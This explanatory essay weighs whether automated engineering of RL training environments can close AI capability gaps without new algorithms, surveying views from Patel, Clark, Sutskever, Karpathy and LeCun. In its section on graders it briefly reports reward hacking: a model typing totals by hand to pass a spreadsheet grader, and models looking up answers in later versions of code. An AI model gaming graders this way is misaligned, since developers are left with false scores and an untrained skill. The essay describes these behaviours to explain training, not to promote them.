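# Can automated engineering close AI capability gaps without new algorithms?

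## How a gap in a model's abilities is closed by training

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, acquires its abilities in stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. All later training is called post-training. A growing part of it is practice, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and small changes to the model's internal numbers (its weights) make the better attempts more likely. The resulting models handle some work as reliably as a skilled person but fail at other work that looks no harder. Each kind of task they fail in this way is called a capability gap.

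AI developers close many gaps in a model's abilities with laborious methods they already understand. They build practice material for the missing skill, run the training, and find out why runs fail. AI systems are doing a growing share of this work. Some researchers expect that automating enough of it will make up for the weaknesses in how today's models learn, while others expect those weaknesses to remain until someone invents a better way of learning.

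### From a failure to a set of graded tasks

A model might write sound spreadsheet formulas but get pivot tables wrong. A pivot table groups the raw rows of a spreadsheet, such as a list of sales, into totals by region or month.

Developers can notice such a gap from records of real use. A conference talk published by AI Engineer (2026) recommends these records as raw material because they show what users ask for and where to look for failures, though they don't include quality ratings. The cause is often an ordinary problem with the data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes between too little data, poor data and missing coverage. As an example of missing coverage, a developer may have plenty of finished financial models in Excel but no record of anyone building one step by step.

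The next step is to build a training environment, a simulated workplace where the model can practise. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment-building startups for the research group Epoch AI, use this same example, with a clone of Excel as the environment. Each task has a prompt ("create a pivot table showing revenue by region") and a grader, which compares the model's output with a reference solution. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout. A single clone can support hundreds of tasks, so most of the later effort goes into the tasks.

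*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an environment as a set of hidden states, a set of actions, a rule for the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a rule for what the agent observes, a reward function, and a discount factor that weights later rewards. In the pivot table example, the state is the workbook, the actions are edits and commands, and the agent observes only the cells it reads.

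Training requires a copy of the environment because the model must attempt a task many times from the same starting point. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a thousand agents can each work on their own copy of a code repository, but Amazon would soon detect and block a thousand agents practising the same checkout on its live site.

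*Spreadsheet-RL* (2026), from researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Meta, combines these parts for Excel. Each task comes from a real spreadsheet problem and includes one or more starting workbooks, a plain-language instruction, the correct final workbook, and a list of the cell ranges to be scored. The model works in real Excel over many turns. The grader then has Excel recalculate the workbook and compares the result with the correct workbook.

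Graders are harder to write than this suggests. A grader that compared only the final numbers would give full marks to a model that typed in the totals by hand, even though those totals wouldn't update when somebody changed the data. Getting a high score without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. In coding tasks, for example, models have looked up the answer in later versions of the same code. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality in an environment.

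### What a model learns from scored attempts

Reinforcement learning trains a model using scores for its attempts, without worked answers to copy. A score means little without an expected score to compare it with, since a model may get full marks just because the task is easy. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate the expected score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a substitute that takes less computation, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times and uses the average score as the expected score.

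In *DAPO* (2025), a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University sets out the formula. Each attempt receives an "advantage", which determines how strongly the update pushes the model toward or away from what it did in that attempt:

advantage = (score of this attempt − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

If two of eight attempts at a pivot table succeed and score 1, while the other six score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to repeat the steps of the two successful attempts. If all eight fail, or all eight succeed, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update.

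A model learns from a task only when the outcome is uncertain. Jiaxin Zhang's *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (2026) expresses this uncertainty as the variance of a pass-or-fail score, p(1 − p), where p is the model's current success rate on the task. The variance is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is 0.5.

A model can still be trained on a task it rarely solves if the developer runs enough attempts, or rollouts. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. At a 2% success rate, the chance of at least one success is 15% with eight rollouts, about 73% with 64 (1 − 0.98^64), and 92% with 128. A lone success among 64 is also weighted heavily, since the formula gives it an advantage of about +7.9.

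If a model's true success rate on a task is 0%, extra rollouts do not help. Developers then write easier versions of the task, or first train the model to imitate successful demonstrations until it succeeds occasionally. Some keep a few tasks that look impossible in the training set, because the model can become able to solve them as it improves on easier ones.

Many rollouts are wasted in practice. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) reports figures for a model with 0.6 billion weights, averaged over its first 200 training steps with eight rollouts per task. About 61% of the groups were all wrong and 5% all right, so the model could learn from only the remaining 34% or so. For two larger models, the useful share was 44–49%.

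Under one family of methods, a group of rollouts that all score alike teaches the model nothing in that training step, but the same task may still provide a signal at other times. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) tracked 156 tasks across five runs with groups of eight, and every task gave a signal in at least one run. Groups with mixed scores don't guarantee learning, since about 35 of the tasks received at least as many useful steps as the average learnable task and still improved slowly. Newer methods also recover some of the lost signal. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) describes a way to allocate more rollouts to hard tasks, and *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) cites several attempts to get a signal from groups that all score alike.

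### Finding out what went wrong

Many training runs disappoint, and the score alone is not enough to explain why. Zhang recommends looking at the rollouts first. The model may repeat the same command, run out of turns or stop too early, and the remedy is more tasks that exercise that weakness. Training statistics can also help with the diagnosis. If every attempt scores zero in most groups of pivot-table attempts, the tasks are either too hard for now and need splitting into smaller steps, or they are broken. A human expert can rule out a broken task by solving it without seeing the answer. If the model does well on its practice tasks but badly on a separate test that people wrote, this suggests that the practice tasks oversimplify the real ones.

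The Chinese company DeepSeek reported a score of 47% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model. The DAPO team's first run on the same model, using the plain GRPO algorithm, reached only 30%. The team found that the model's attempts at a given problem were becoming nearly identical, so it stopped exploring, and that the grader penalized sound reasoning for running too long. After the team fixed these and other faults, the model reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used.

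Once the pivot-table environment works, the developer can reuse it for later models. It can be added to the collection for the next large training run, alongside environments for tasks such as code and web browsing. Successful rollouts can also serve as worked examples in an earlier stage of training. The next model then starts without that gap, and the developer moves on to another gap. AI systems can already generate some environments automatically, so the whole loop looks like a candidate for automation.

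### Where routine engineering ends

Fixing the pivot tables didn't require a new algorithm. The work was routine engineering, which applies known training methods to a new target by building environments and data, tuning settings, and running and repairing training runs. Creating a new set of graded spreadsheet tasks is clearly routine in this sense. A new algorithm is a change to the model's architecture or learning rule that gives more ability from the same computing power or data. A clear example is the transformer, the 2017 network design on which today's large language models are based.

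Much of what developers do lies between engineering and new algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as anything that lowers the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. That definition covers both the transformer and filtering bad text out of the training data, and Epoch AI concedes that "algorithmic progress", the usual name for the category, is probably a misnomer. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) uses a much narrower definition, accepting only a short list of high-impact changes as truly algorithmic. The main ones are reinforcement learning on checkable answers and a training stage between pre-training and post-training, and Millidge adds that both depend vitally on their datasets.

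Faster low-level code lets a chip do the same arithmetic in less time, so the model learns no more per calculation but more per hour of chip use. Whether that counts as "more ability from the same computing power" depends on whether computing power is measured in calculations or chip hours. Hyperparameter search, which tries out settings such as the size of each update, does not change the learning rule but can matter as much as changing it.

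DAPO's repairs show how much hangs on the labels. The team added them one at a time:

| Change, in the order added | AIME 2024 score (%) | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | starting point |
| Ignore attempts cut off for length | 36 | data filtering |
| Raise the cap on how much an update may favour an unlikely word | 38 | setting |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41 | grader |
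| Give each word equal weight, instead of each attempt | 42 | learning rule |
| Replace tasks that score all right or all wrong | 50 | data filtering |

The classification in the last column is debatable, and adding the changes in a different order might have divided the gains differently. By this classification, only one of the twenty points came from a change to the learning rule itself, yet the team presents the whole package as an algorithm. Whether the twenty points are evidence for or against the need for new algorithms depends on whether the reader accepts that label or regards the package as careful tuning.

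Whether automated engineering can close capability gaps without new algorithms can depend entirely on what counts as a new algorithm. If every useful tweak counts, routine work can achieve hardly anything alone, but if only inventions on the scale of the transformer count, almost every other improvement is routine work. The strict definition, which requires a change in architecture or learning rule, at least reflects a difference in the work involved. An engineer or an AI system can find a better setting by trying values and watching the score, but no amount of tuning earlier networks would have produced the transformer.

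### The two abilities in dispute

People most often name two missing abilities as ones that may need a new algorithm. One is sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to acquire a skill. A new office worker may pick up pivot tables from a few examples, while a model in training may need thousands of scored attempts. Patel estimates that models in training are a millionth as sample-efficient as humans, but he doesn't explain how he got that figure, so it is best read as "very much worse". Reinforcement learning itself is part of the reason. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains that a model in pre-training can learn from every token (a word or part of a word), whereas a model under reinforcement learning may write thousands or even millions of tokens before it gets a single result.

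Continual learning means that a model keeps what it learns from experience during use, as well as what it learns in separate training runs. Current models learn quickly from the text within a session, but their weights don't change. If a user corrects a model on Monday, the correction is missing from a new session on Tuesday unless someone has saved it as notes.

Patel argues that getting a model to learn lastingly from a job is closely linked to getting it to learn from little data, because a single job supplies little data. The existing models that do learn from live use fit his point. For example, the code editor Cursor has an autocomplete model that learns this way, but it needs to learn only one thing and has more than 400 million requests a day to learn it from.

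The weak form of the question about automated engineering is whether routine work can close particular gaps, such as pivot tables, one after another. The strong form is whether enough routine work can give a model the competence with any unfamiliar tool or workplace that sample efficiency and continual learning would provide, without a developer first building an environment for it. Closing particular gaps would not show that routine work can produce this general competence. Forethought illustrates the difference with board games. A network trained on chess is poor at Go, but AlphaZero, the learning algorithm that mastered chess, also mastered Go.

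According to Patel, the leading labs are betting that the answer to the strong form of the question is yes. They expect a model that practises on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments to acquire general problem-solving habits, and they expect learning within ever longer sessions to substitute for lasting changes to the weights. Patel considers it an open empirical question whether raising spending on environments from billions of dollars to a trillion would produce a fully general intelligence of that kind.

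## The case that automated routine work can replace new algorithms

Some supporters of the strong form accept that today's models lack continual learning and need far too much practice. They argue that AI agents could make up for both weaknesses with labour. When a model couldn't do a task, the agents would do step by step what a better learning algorithm would do automatically.

### Labour in place of a learning algorithm

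The argument starts from the two missing abilities, continual learning and sample efficiency. These may be one ability, since sample efficiency may be little more than a measure of how well continual learning works. Developers can already give a model a lasting new skill by building graded tasks and training on them. To do this for itself, a model would need to turn its own experience, such as a failed job or a user's correction, into training tasks with graders, and to debug the training when it goes wrong. Both skills are fairly narrow and amount to routine engineering, so developers could train models in them much as they train models to write code. A model with both could add skills to later versions of itself without a new algorithm.

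Under this scheme, if a user corrects an AI office assistant, an agent reads the record of the session, works out what the assistant misunderstood, writes fifty variations of the task with a grader for each, and queues them for training. A second agent monitors the training run and fixes it if scores stop improving. The assistant's weights reflect the correction only after the next update, which may be months away, whereas a human assistant would learn from that one example immediately.

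Supporters concede that this approach is inefficient, but they compare it to the work of human computers in the seventeenth century, who did long calculations by hand. A machine does the same arithmetic far more efficiently, but an astronomer who needed a table of planetary positions was much better off with slow hand calculation than with none. AI labour is also easier to expand, because a developer can run as many copies of an agent as its chips allow, while an astronomer had to find and train each human computer.

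The analogy assumes that the work can be reduced to a procedure. Human computers followed methods that mathematicians had already worked out, so any careful person could do the calculations. Drawing the right lesson from a failed job may not be reducible in this way.

Most of the argument's premises are empirical. Experiments could show whether writing training tasks and debugging training are narrow skills that carry over from one field to another, and whether practice on self-made tasks improves performance in the real job. AI labour plainly scales in the number of agents, but twice as many agents may not produce twice as much useful training, because they share a limited supply of chips. Only the last step is close to a matter of definition. If a system gains lasting skills from its own experience at a useful speed, for practical purposes it has continual learning, even if a staff of agents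 does the learning.

### Writing tasks beyond the model's own ability

Critics object that a model seems badly placed to teach a skill it lacks, because a teacher has to know the field. Supporters answer that posing a problem takes less knowledge than solving it. A student reading a textbook notices points that don't seem to fit together well before being able to resolve them. A model could turn each of these confusions into a training task. After training on them, it would understand the next chapter well enough to notice new confusions there, and could repeat the process with deeper material.

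This would suit reinforcement learning, because a question that a model can only just formulate is fairly likely to be one it solves only some of the time. Grading the answers is harder. Tests and proof checkers can confirm answers in programming and formal mathematics even when the model rarely gets them right, but in a field like management, the model may have no way to check whether its answer resolves its confusion or only appears to.

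Letting the model keep notes, or giving it room for more text in each session, would be cheaper than automated training. Supporters of automated training doubt that these methods can produce deep enough skills. A model can't learn to play chess like a top professional by reading about chess within a session, however much text it has room for. But reinforcement learning on checkable answers has brought models to gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Automated training might therefore produce deeper skills than the first commercial versions of continual learning, if those mainly increase how much information a model can use in a session.

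I roughly estimate that the money spent on a gigawatt of computing power over three months could buy nearly a billion practice tasks. Suppose a gigawatt costs $12 billion a year, or $3 billion for three months. At $10 per million tokens, that buys 300 trillion tokens. A task with 16 rollouts of 20,000 tokens each uses 320,000 tokens, so 300 trillion tokens are enough for about 940 million tasks.

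People could not write a billion tasks by hand. Mechanize, a startup that builds training environments, says each one takes an engineer a week to build and targets one failure seen in a leading model. If each environment supported 500 tasks, a billion tasks would take two million weeks of work, or about 40,000 engineers working for a year. Only automation could plausibly fill the available computing time with distinct tasks. But a billion tasks might not be worth having, since automatically written tasks may be near-copies of one another.

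Even with free labour, the inefficiency would still use a great deal of computing power, especially for the first model to learn a skill. Later models could imitate the first using less computing power, or skip the training and pass the job to a specialist model. A developer might then be able to obtain any skill it chose to pay for, without having one model with all of them. Such a system would still offer less than a capable new employee, because it could handle an unfamiliar workplace only after training for it, which takes time and chips.

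### Clark's argument that most progress is engineering

Jack Clark argues in *Import AI 455*, a May 2026 essay in his newsletter, that AI advances mostly through routine engineering. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. In his account, researchers take a system that works, scale up some part of it, see what breaks, find an engineering fix, and scale it up again. The exceptions he names are the transformer and the mixture-of-experts design, which saves computation by using only part of the network for each token. His claim matters because automating routine work will not take AI far if progress comes mainly from rare insights.

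Clark adds that much other research consists of rerunning existing experiments with different settings. Human intuition helps choose the settings, but a program can also search through them. Many of a researcher's daily tasks, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, take a person a few hours, and current models can work independently for that long. Clark cites benchmark scores for coding, reproducing papers and fine-tuning models, and concludes that AI can already automate large parts of AI engineering and perhaps all of it. Even uncreative systems could then improve themselves, although more slowly than systems with new ideas.

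Routine steps can make up nearly all of the work in AI and still depend on a few inventions, such as the transformer. Clark's argument from the field's history therefore holds only if existing inventions are enough to close the remaining gaps.

In the May essay, Clark estimated about a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, could train its own successor with no human involvement. He gave a 30% chance for 2027. He thought a demonstration with a smaller model might come within a year or two.

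Clark also conceded that AI couldn't yet invent radical new ideas. One of his examples of possible creativity was a project in which mathematicians used a Gemini model to work on around 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős. They got 13 solutions and considered one interesting. In the ten years since the Go program AlphaGo played its famously surprising Move 37, nothing more impressive had replaced it, and Clark took this as weak evidence against AI creativity.

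The 60% is not the probability that routine work is enough, because a model might train its successor partly by inventing a new algorithm. Clark said he didn't expect the event in 2027 because AI research needs some creativity, which AI systems had not yet shown in a major way. So although he argues that uncreative systems could improve themselves, his dates depend partly on whether AI systems become creative.

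Clark says he would change his mind if no model can train its successor by the end of 2028. He would take this as a sign of a fundamental deficiency in current methods that people will have to fix by inventing something. This is a concession to the other side, but models could also miss that deadline for more ordinary reasons, such as the cost of training a frontier model or a developer's decision to keep people involved.

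One objection is consistent with much of what Clark says about engineering. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that the AI researcher Herbie Bradley expects models to take over junior researchers' work, but not research judgement. Research judgement is the ability to choose which question or experiment is worth pursuing before the result is known.

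In October 2026 Clark brought his forecast forward. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) quotes him as thinking that "full RSI" is now more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. In RSI, or recursive self-improvement, an AI system builds a better one, which builds a better one still. Clark's reasons concern creativity and judgement. In *Import AI 469*, Clark (2026) had already written that he saw some creative intuition in Anthropic's model Fable, based on a test of how well models discover the unwritten rules of games.

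By October he could also point to results in mathematics that looked creative and to a new benchmark. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) found that the best model matched human experts' scores while using less computing power for its experiments. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) points out that the test supplied the research problems and didn't require any model to train a successor.

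The revision adds little support to the case that routine work is enough. Clark's later reasons make self-improvement look nearer by weakening the assumption that AI systems are uncreative. If the systems become creative enough to invent learning algorithms, progress will no longer have to come from routine work alone.

### Training one skill after another

A more modest argument depends on neither creative AI systems nor a substitute for continual learning. Developers already have a pipeline that closes one capability gap after another, as with the pivot tables. Supporters think repeating this process could automate most jobs within a decade or so, even if models never learn as efficiently as people.

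Even extremely inefficient training can be worth the money if enough people use the result. Mercor (2025) compares filing a tax return, which has to be done again every year, with teaching a model to file tax returns, which a developer pays for once and can then use without limit. Mercor supplies human experts to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but that doesn't affect the reasoning. If teaching a skill costs $10 million and each use saves $50, the training pays for itself after 200,000 uses, leaving aside the cost of running the model.

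The same reasoning works less well for small or local tasks. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a dinner where a biologist mentioned having to judge whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel answers that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training loop for every small part of their job. A single laboratory may need a particular judgement about its slides only a few hundred times, whereas millions of people need tax returns.

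Automation could change which tasks are worth training a model to do. If only one laboratory needs a particular judgement, a week of an engineer's time is too expensive, but a hundred dollars' worth of agent time might not be. Patel's objection weakens as agents take over more of the human work that each small task requires.

Some people make a bolder claim, that today's systems would transform the economy even if all AI progress stopped. Patel rejects this claim in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. Patel thinks large companies have made little use of language models because it is hard to get humanlike work out of models that lack abilities such as continual learning. The pipeline argument can still hold despite this objection, because its supporters expect developers to keep training models for each new job.

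Some supporters get from this weak form to the strong form by relying on transfer, where training on some tasks improves performance on tasks outside the training set. They point out that Claude got better at playing Pokémon, as far as they know without being trained on it. If models become large enough and practise on enough different tasks, each new skill might need less extra training than the last, until a model could learn a new job from a few examples. The Pokémon case is thin evidence for this, since developers say little about their training data and outsiders can't check what related practice Claude had.

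Others regard the whole company, with its agents, environments and training runs, as one learning system, so no single model has to be a fast learner. Developers took their models from weak to very strong at mathematics in about two years, faster than a person learns the same material at school and university. In calendar time, such a company may already learn some subjects faster than people do. However, it needs vastly more practice, and it has so far shown this speed mainly in mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check.

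The labour argument and the transfer argument both lead to the strong form, but they rest on different assumptions. If agents can reliably write tasks and repair training in any field, the system can learn whatever it needs even if skills stay separate. If they can't, the strong form depends on transfer. Mercor's argument about fixed costs supports only the weak form. Clark's forecast about AI systems building their successors would support the strong form only if those successors could also learn unfamiliar jobs without special environments.

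Supporters of the strong form don't have to think this outcome is likely. They can consider automated routine work the most plausible way for very general AI to arrive by 2027 and still expect it to arrive later, through a breakthrough or sheer scale. Some supporters also argue that if current methods prove insufficient, automated engineering will speed up research enough to produce the missing algorithm within a few years instead of decades. That may be true, but a new algorithm would still be needed.

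## The case that some gaps need new algorithms or expert judgement

Automated engineering can replace a better learning algorithm only if agents can write good training tasks in any field, including fields where they and their developers have little experience. Critics doubt that this is a single skill. An accountant can learn to build an accounting environment fairly quickly, but most of the difficulty is in knowing accounting, which doesn't help much in other fields.

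### Teaching a subject without knowing it

Some training faults, such as unstable updates, badly chosen settings and well-known software traps, look alike in every field, so agents could learn once how to fix them. But to notice that a model has learned a trick that works only in the practice environment, an agent has to know what the real job demands. For example, an accountant would see at once why a pivot-table grader mustn't accept totals typed in by hand, but an agent that knew Excel's commands without knowing why offices keep workbooks might miss the problem.

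Choosing what to teach is hard for the same reason. If a manager rejects an AI assistant's sales report, the assistant may have misunderstood how the company counts revenue, or the manager may have just wanted something shorter that day. Only the misunderstanding would justify creating fifty practice tasks, and it takes knowledge of the business to tell which explanation is right.

Some critics compare the hope for a general teaching skill to a plan for becoming a chess grandmaster by first mastering "learning chess" and then studying chess for an hour. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since a developer wants thousands of skills and can spread the effort of building a general method across all of them. Defenders point out that evolution shaped the human brain for far longer than any player studies chess. But evolution produced a very good learner, which developers lack, so this defence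 is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody needs a new learning algorithm.

Supporters mainly reply that posing a useful problem takes less expertise than solving it, so a model can advance the way a student works through a textbook. How far it can advance depends on what grades the answers.

Automated engineering could get a long way in formal mathematics. A model that doesn't see why a theorem needs one of its conditions can drop the condition and set itself the task of proving or refuting the result. A proof checker can verify a success, however rare, whether or not the model understands the subject. As long as the model has translated its question correctly into the formal language, its misunderstanding won't make the score wrong. A badly chosen question can still waste computing power on a true but useless result, but it won't teach the model anything false. The blogger thesephist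 (2025), in *Updates on 2025/1/25*, suspects that good taste in questions will be much harder to build than good taste in solving problems.

The reply is much weaker for Patel's biologist, who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage. The difficulty is entirely in knowing the answer, since anyone can pose the question. Suppose a model labels 80 dots in 100 correctly and consistently mistakes one kind of debris for macrophages. If it grades its practice with its own labels, its score can rise towards 100% while its real accuracy stays at 80%. The biologist could label a few hundred dots, or the laboratory could stain the slides for a protein that macrophages carry, but then the knowledge comes from an expert or an experiment.

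Students with textbooks also depend on outside checks, such as answer keys, worked examples and teachers. A learner can keep extending what it knows as long as something other than its own judgement can easily check its answers. A sales forecast can't be checked until next quarter's sales come in, and it may be years before anyone can tell clearly whether a company's strategy worked. Developers might therefore be able to train a model in any one skill they choose, but not in all of them.

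### Choosing which experiment to run

When no known method closes a gap, somebody has to decide what to try next. Herbie Bradley, a doctoral student at Cambridge and a researcher at EleutherAI according to his Bennett School biography, pressed Clark on this after the May 2026 essay. Bradley accepts that AI research is in principle a search problem, and that enough computing power would eventually produce progress without research taste. But the number of possible experiments is huge, and creative insight is a powerful shortcut. If models can't supply that insight, Bradley expects only a modest speed-up overall.

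Expert judgement can greatly reduce the number of training runs to consider. Twenty yes-or-no design choices allow about a million runs, but a researcher whose experience settles ten of those choices in advance has to consider only 1,024. The work left to researchers can also limit how much automation speeds up research. If choosing experiments took four-fifths of a researcher's time, automating all the rest would make the research only 25% faster.

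Clark largely conceded the point, telling Bradley that his own uncertainty was about the distinction between engineering and invention. But he argued that big new insights are rare, and that better engineering alone would still produce faster companies that need fewer people. That argument is about the economy and doesn't show that engineering can supply a missing learning ability.

Bradley's objection has little force against the weak form of the question. A developer closing the pivot-table gap already knows roughly what will work, so little search is needed, but nobody has a comparable recipe for continual learning.

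Bradley also thinks AI could make some discoveries that people miss. Language models are trained on text from far more fields than any person has studied, so they may find advances that are easy for anyone who knows two distant subjects. His example is optimizers, the rules that adjust a model's weights in training, where ideas from statistical physics have already helped. He is more doubtful about fully automating work on training data, because he thinks it still depends heavily on taste. If he is right, AI might discover a new learning rule before it can reliably do the supposedly routine job of choosing training data.

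Attempts to measure research judgement give mixed results. *TastyBench* asked models which of two summarized papers would gain citations faster. The models did badly, although the researchers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of taste. In *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, Wenbo describes second-hand a test that Anthropic ran on real research sessions in 2026, in which models did better. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed a better next step than the human researcher in 50% of cases, and Claude Mythos did so in 60%. Together with the TasteVal result that Clark cites, this makes it hard to argue that models have no research judgement. But picking the next step in somebody else's project is easier than planning a research agenda that runs for years, which Bradley considers the rarest skill.

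### Models that need too much practice

Several prominent researchers think the problem lies in the learning method itself. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He suspects developers also choose training environments with public tests in mind, which would help explain why scores have risen faster than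 usefulness.

Sutskever accepts that evolution helps explain why people learn vision and movement quickly, but he doubts that it explains mathematics and coding, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without any graded tasks because they can tell how the driving is going. The nearest thing in machine learning is a value function, which estimates partway through a task how well it is going. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but he thinks developers could get the same results more slowly without them. That is close to what supporters of the labour argument believe, but he disagrees with them about generalization, where he believes people use some better principle of learning. He has ideas about what it is but declines to discuss them, so outsiders can't assess this part of his case.

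Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in *AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025) that reinforcement learning amounts to "sucking supervision through a straw". An attempt's pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and on average about 0.14 bits if the model succeeds 2% of the time. The update then makes every step of a successful attempt more likely, including the mistakes. A person would review the work and decide which parts had helped.

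Karpathy also thinks models lack an equivalent of sleep, during which the human brain seems to turn the day's events into lasting knowledge. He imagines a phase in which a model analyses what happened, generates practice data from it, and trains the lessons into a small set of weights, perhaps a separate set for each user. This closely resembles the pipeline that supporters want agents to run. Karpathy may be describing an engineering project as much as a missing algorithm, and he calls the remaining problems tractable. Fortune (2025) reported his estimate that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was at least a decade away. He bases the figure on intuition from about 15 years in the field.

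His practical evidence has become outdated more quickly. Coding agents gave him little help in building nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that trains a small chatbot, because they kept trying to use a standard method of synchronising chips after he had written his own. He concluded that models were poor at writing code nobody had written before. Four months later, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel that some of his engineers no longer wrote any code and that Claude now wrote low-level chip code they used to write themselves. Amodei was describing his own company's product, but low-level chip code is far from boilerplate.

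Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for images, makes the most sweeping objection. According to Brown University (2026), in April he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He acknowledged to Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that they are useful. But he thinks human-level intelligence requires a world model, which predicts the results of an action so that a system can plan. He thinks this model has to learn from video and other sensor data as well as text. His company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to build such systems, so he has a financial stake in the argument, as Amodei does.

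The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* gives LeCun's estimate that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes through vision alone, roughly as much as all the text on the internet. For a child who has been awake for 16,000 hours, that is about 1.7 megabytes a second. The comparison suggests that children learn from more data than people often assume. This weakens the argument from sample efficiency and strengthens the case for training on video. But bytes are a crude measure of what there is to learn, and children who are blind from birth also acquire common sense.

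Patel concludes that robotics is mainly an algorithms problem. People can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little practice and do useful work with them, so the hardware is good enough for many jobs. Yet developers still have to visit a thousand homes to collect examples of folding laundry. Human operators have decades of experience with physical objects, though, so some of their advantage may come from that experience rather than from a better way of learning.

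### Patel's dilemma

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that the growth of training for specific skills shouldn't encourage people who expect AGI soon. Labs pay a supply chain of companies for environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He reasons that training these skills in advance is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI is not near if they won't.

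The dilemma is weaker as evidence of what labs believe. By Mercor's reasoning about one-off training costs, a lab can profit from an environment that pays for itself within a year, even if it expects models to be able to learn on the job in three years. Patel accepts this reasoning for common tools, but argues that most jobs depend on skills and context that differ between companies and even from day to day.

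Another reply is that labs need this training to build an automated AI researcher, which will then discover the better learning algorithm. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem people have worked on without success for most of a century. He adds that nobody needs to teach a model to make PowerPoint slides to automate AI research. His point about slides seems right, but his first argument is weaker, because inventors can build machines with abilities they lack themselves. For example, the engineers who designed the first chess program to beat the world champion couldn't have beaten him themselves.

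Amodei replies that developers don't build environments to cover every skill. He compares them to the text used in pre-training. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of mostly literary writing and generalized poorly, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to pick up patterns it had never seen, such as predicting house prices from a short list of examples. He expects reinforcement learning to generalize better in the same way as the tasks become more varied. If so, a spreadsheet environment is worth building even if the model never needs that spreadsheet skill. But GPT-2 is only an analogy, and it doesn't show how much practice on one kind of job improves performance on another.

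Amodei also thinks that learning within a session may be enough for most purposes. A million tokens is days or weeks of reading for a person, and a coding agent can read a codebase that a new engineer might take six months to understand. Patel responds that code is a special case, because the codebase records much of what a newcomer needs to know. Patel (2025) had probably spent over a hundred hours trying to build small tools that use language models to help produce his podcast, and in February 2026 he was still hiring people for the work. A model might pick clips from a transcript at a seven-out-of-ten level, but he couldn't coach it to improve as he could an employee.

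Supporters of the labour argument can reject the dilemma. If agents learn a job by turning their experience into graded tasks, then building environments is how they learn on the job. Training today's models to write code and repair training runs would prepare them for that. This reply works only if the agents can write and grade tasks in unfamiliar fields, so it depends on answering the objection about expertise.

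### What would prove the critics wrong

Patel has offered the most concrete test. He asked Amodei when he would have no preference between a human editor who had worked with him for six months and an AI that had done the same. Amodei guessed one to three years (early 2027 to early 2029), which he called roughly 50/50. Patel's broader standard for AGI is completely automating 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He expects that by 2030 labs will have made real progress on continual learning and will earn hundreds of billions of dollars, but that he will still be naming missing abilities. He defends moving the goalposts in this way. This makes his position harder to refute, but he has tied it to revenue, because he thinks companies would pay trillions of dollars a year for true AGI.

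Karpathy's standard is an agent that people would choose over an employee or intern. Sutskever pictures something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little at first but can go out and learn to be a programmer or a doctor. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 LeCun pointed to the lack of domestic robots and of cars that can drive themselves anywhere, and said machines couldn't yet do what a 10-year-old can.

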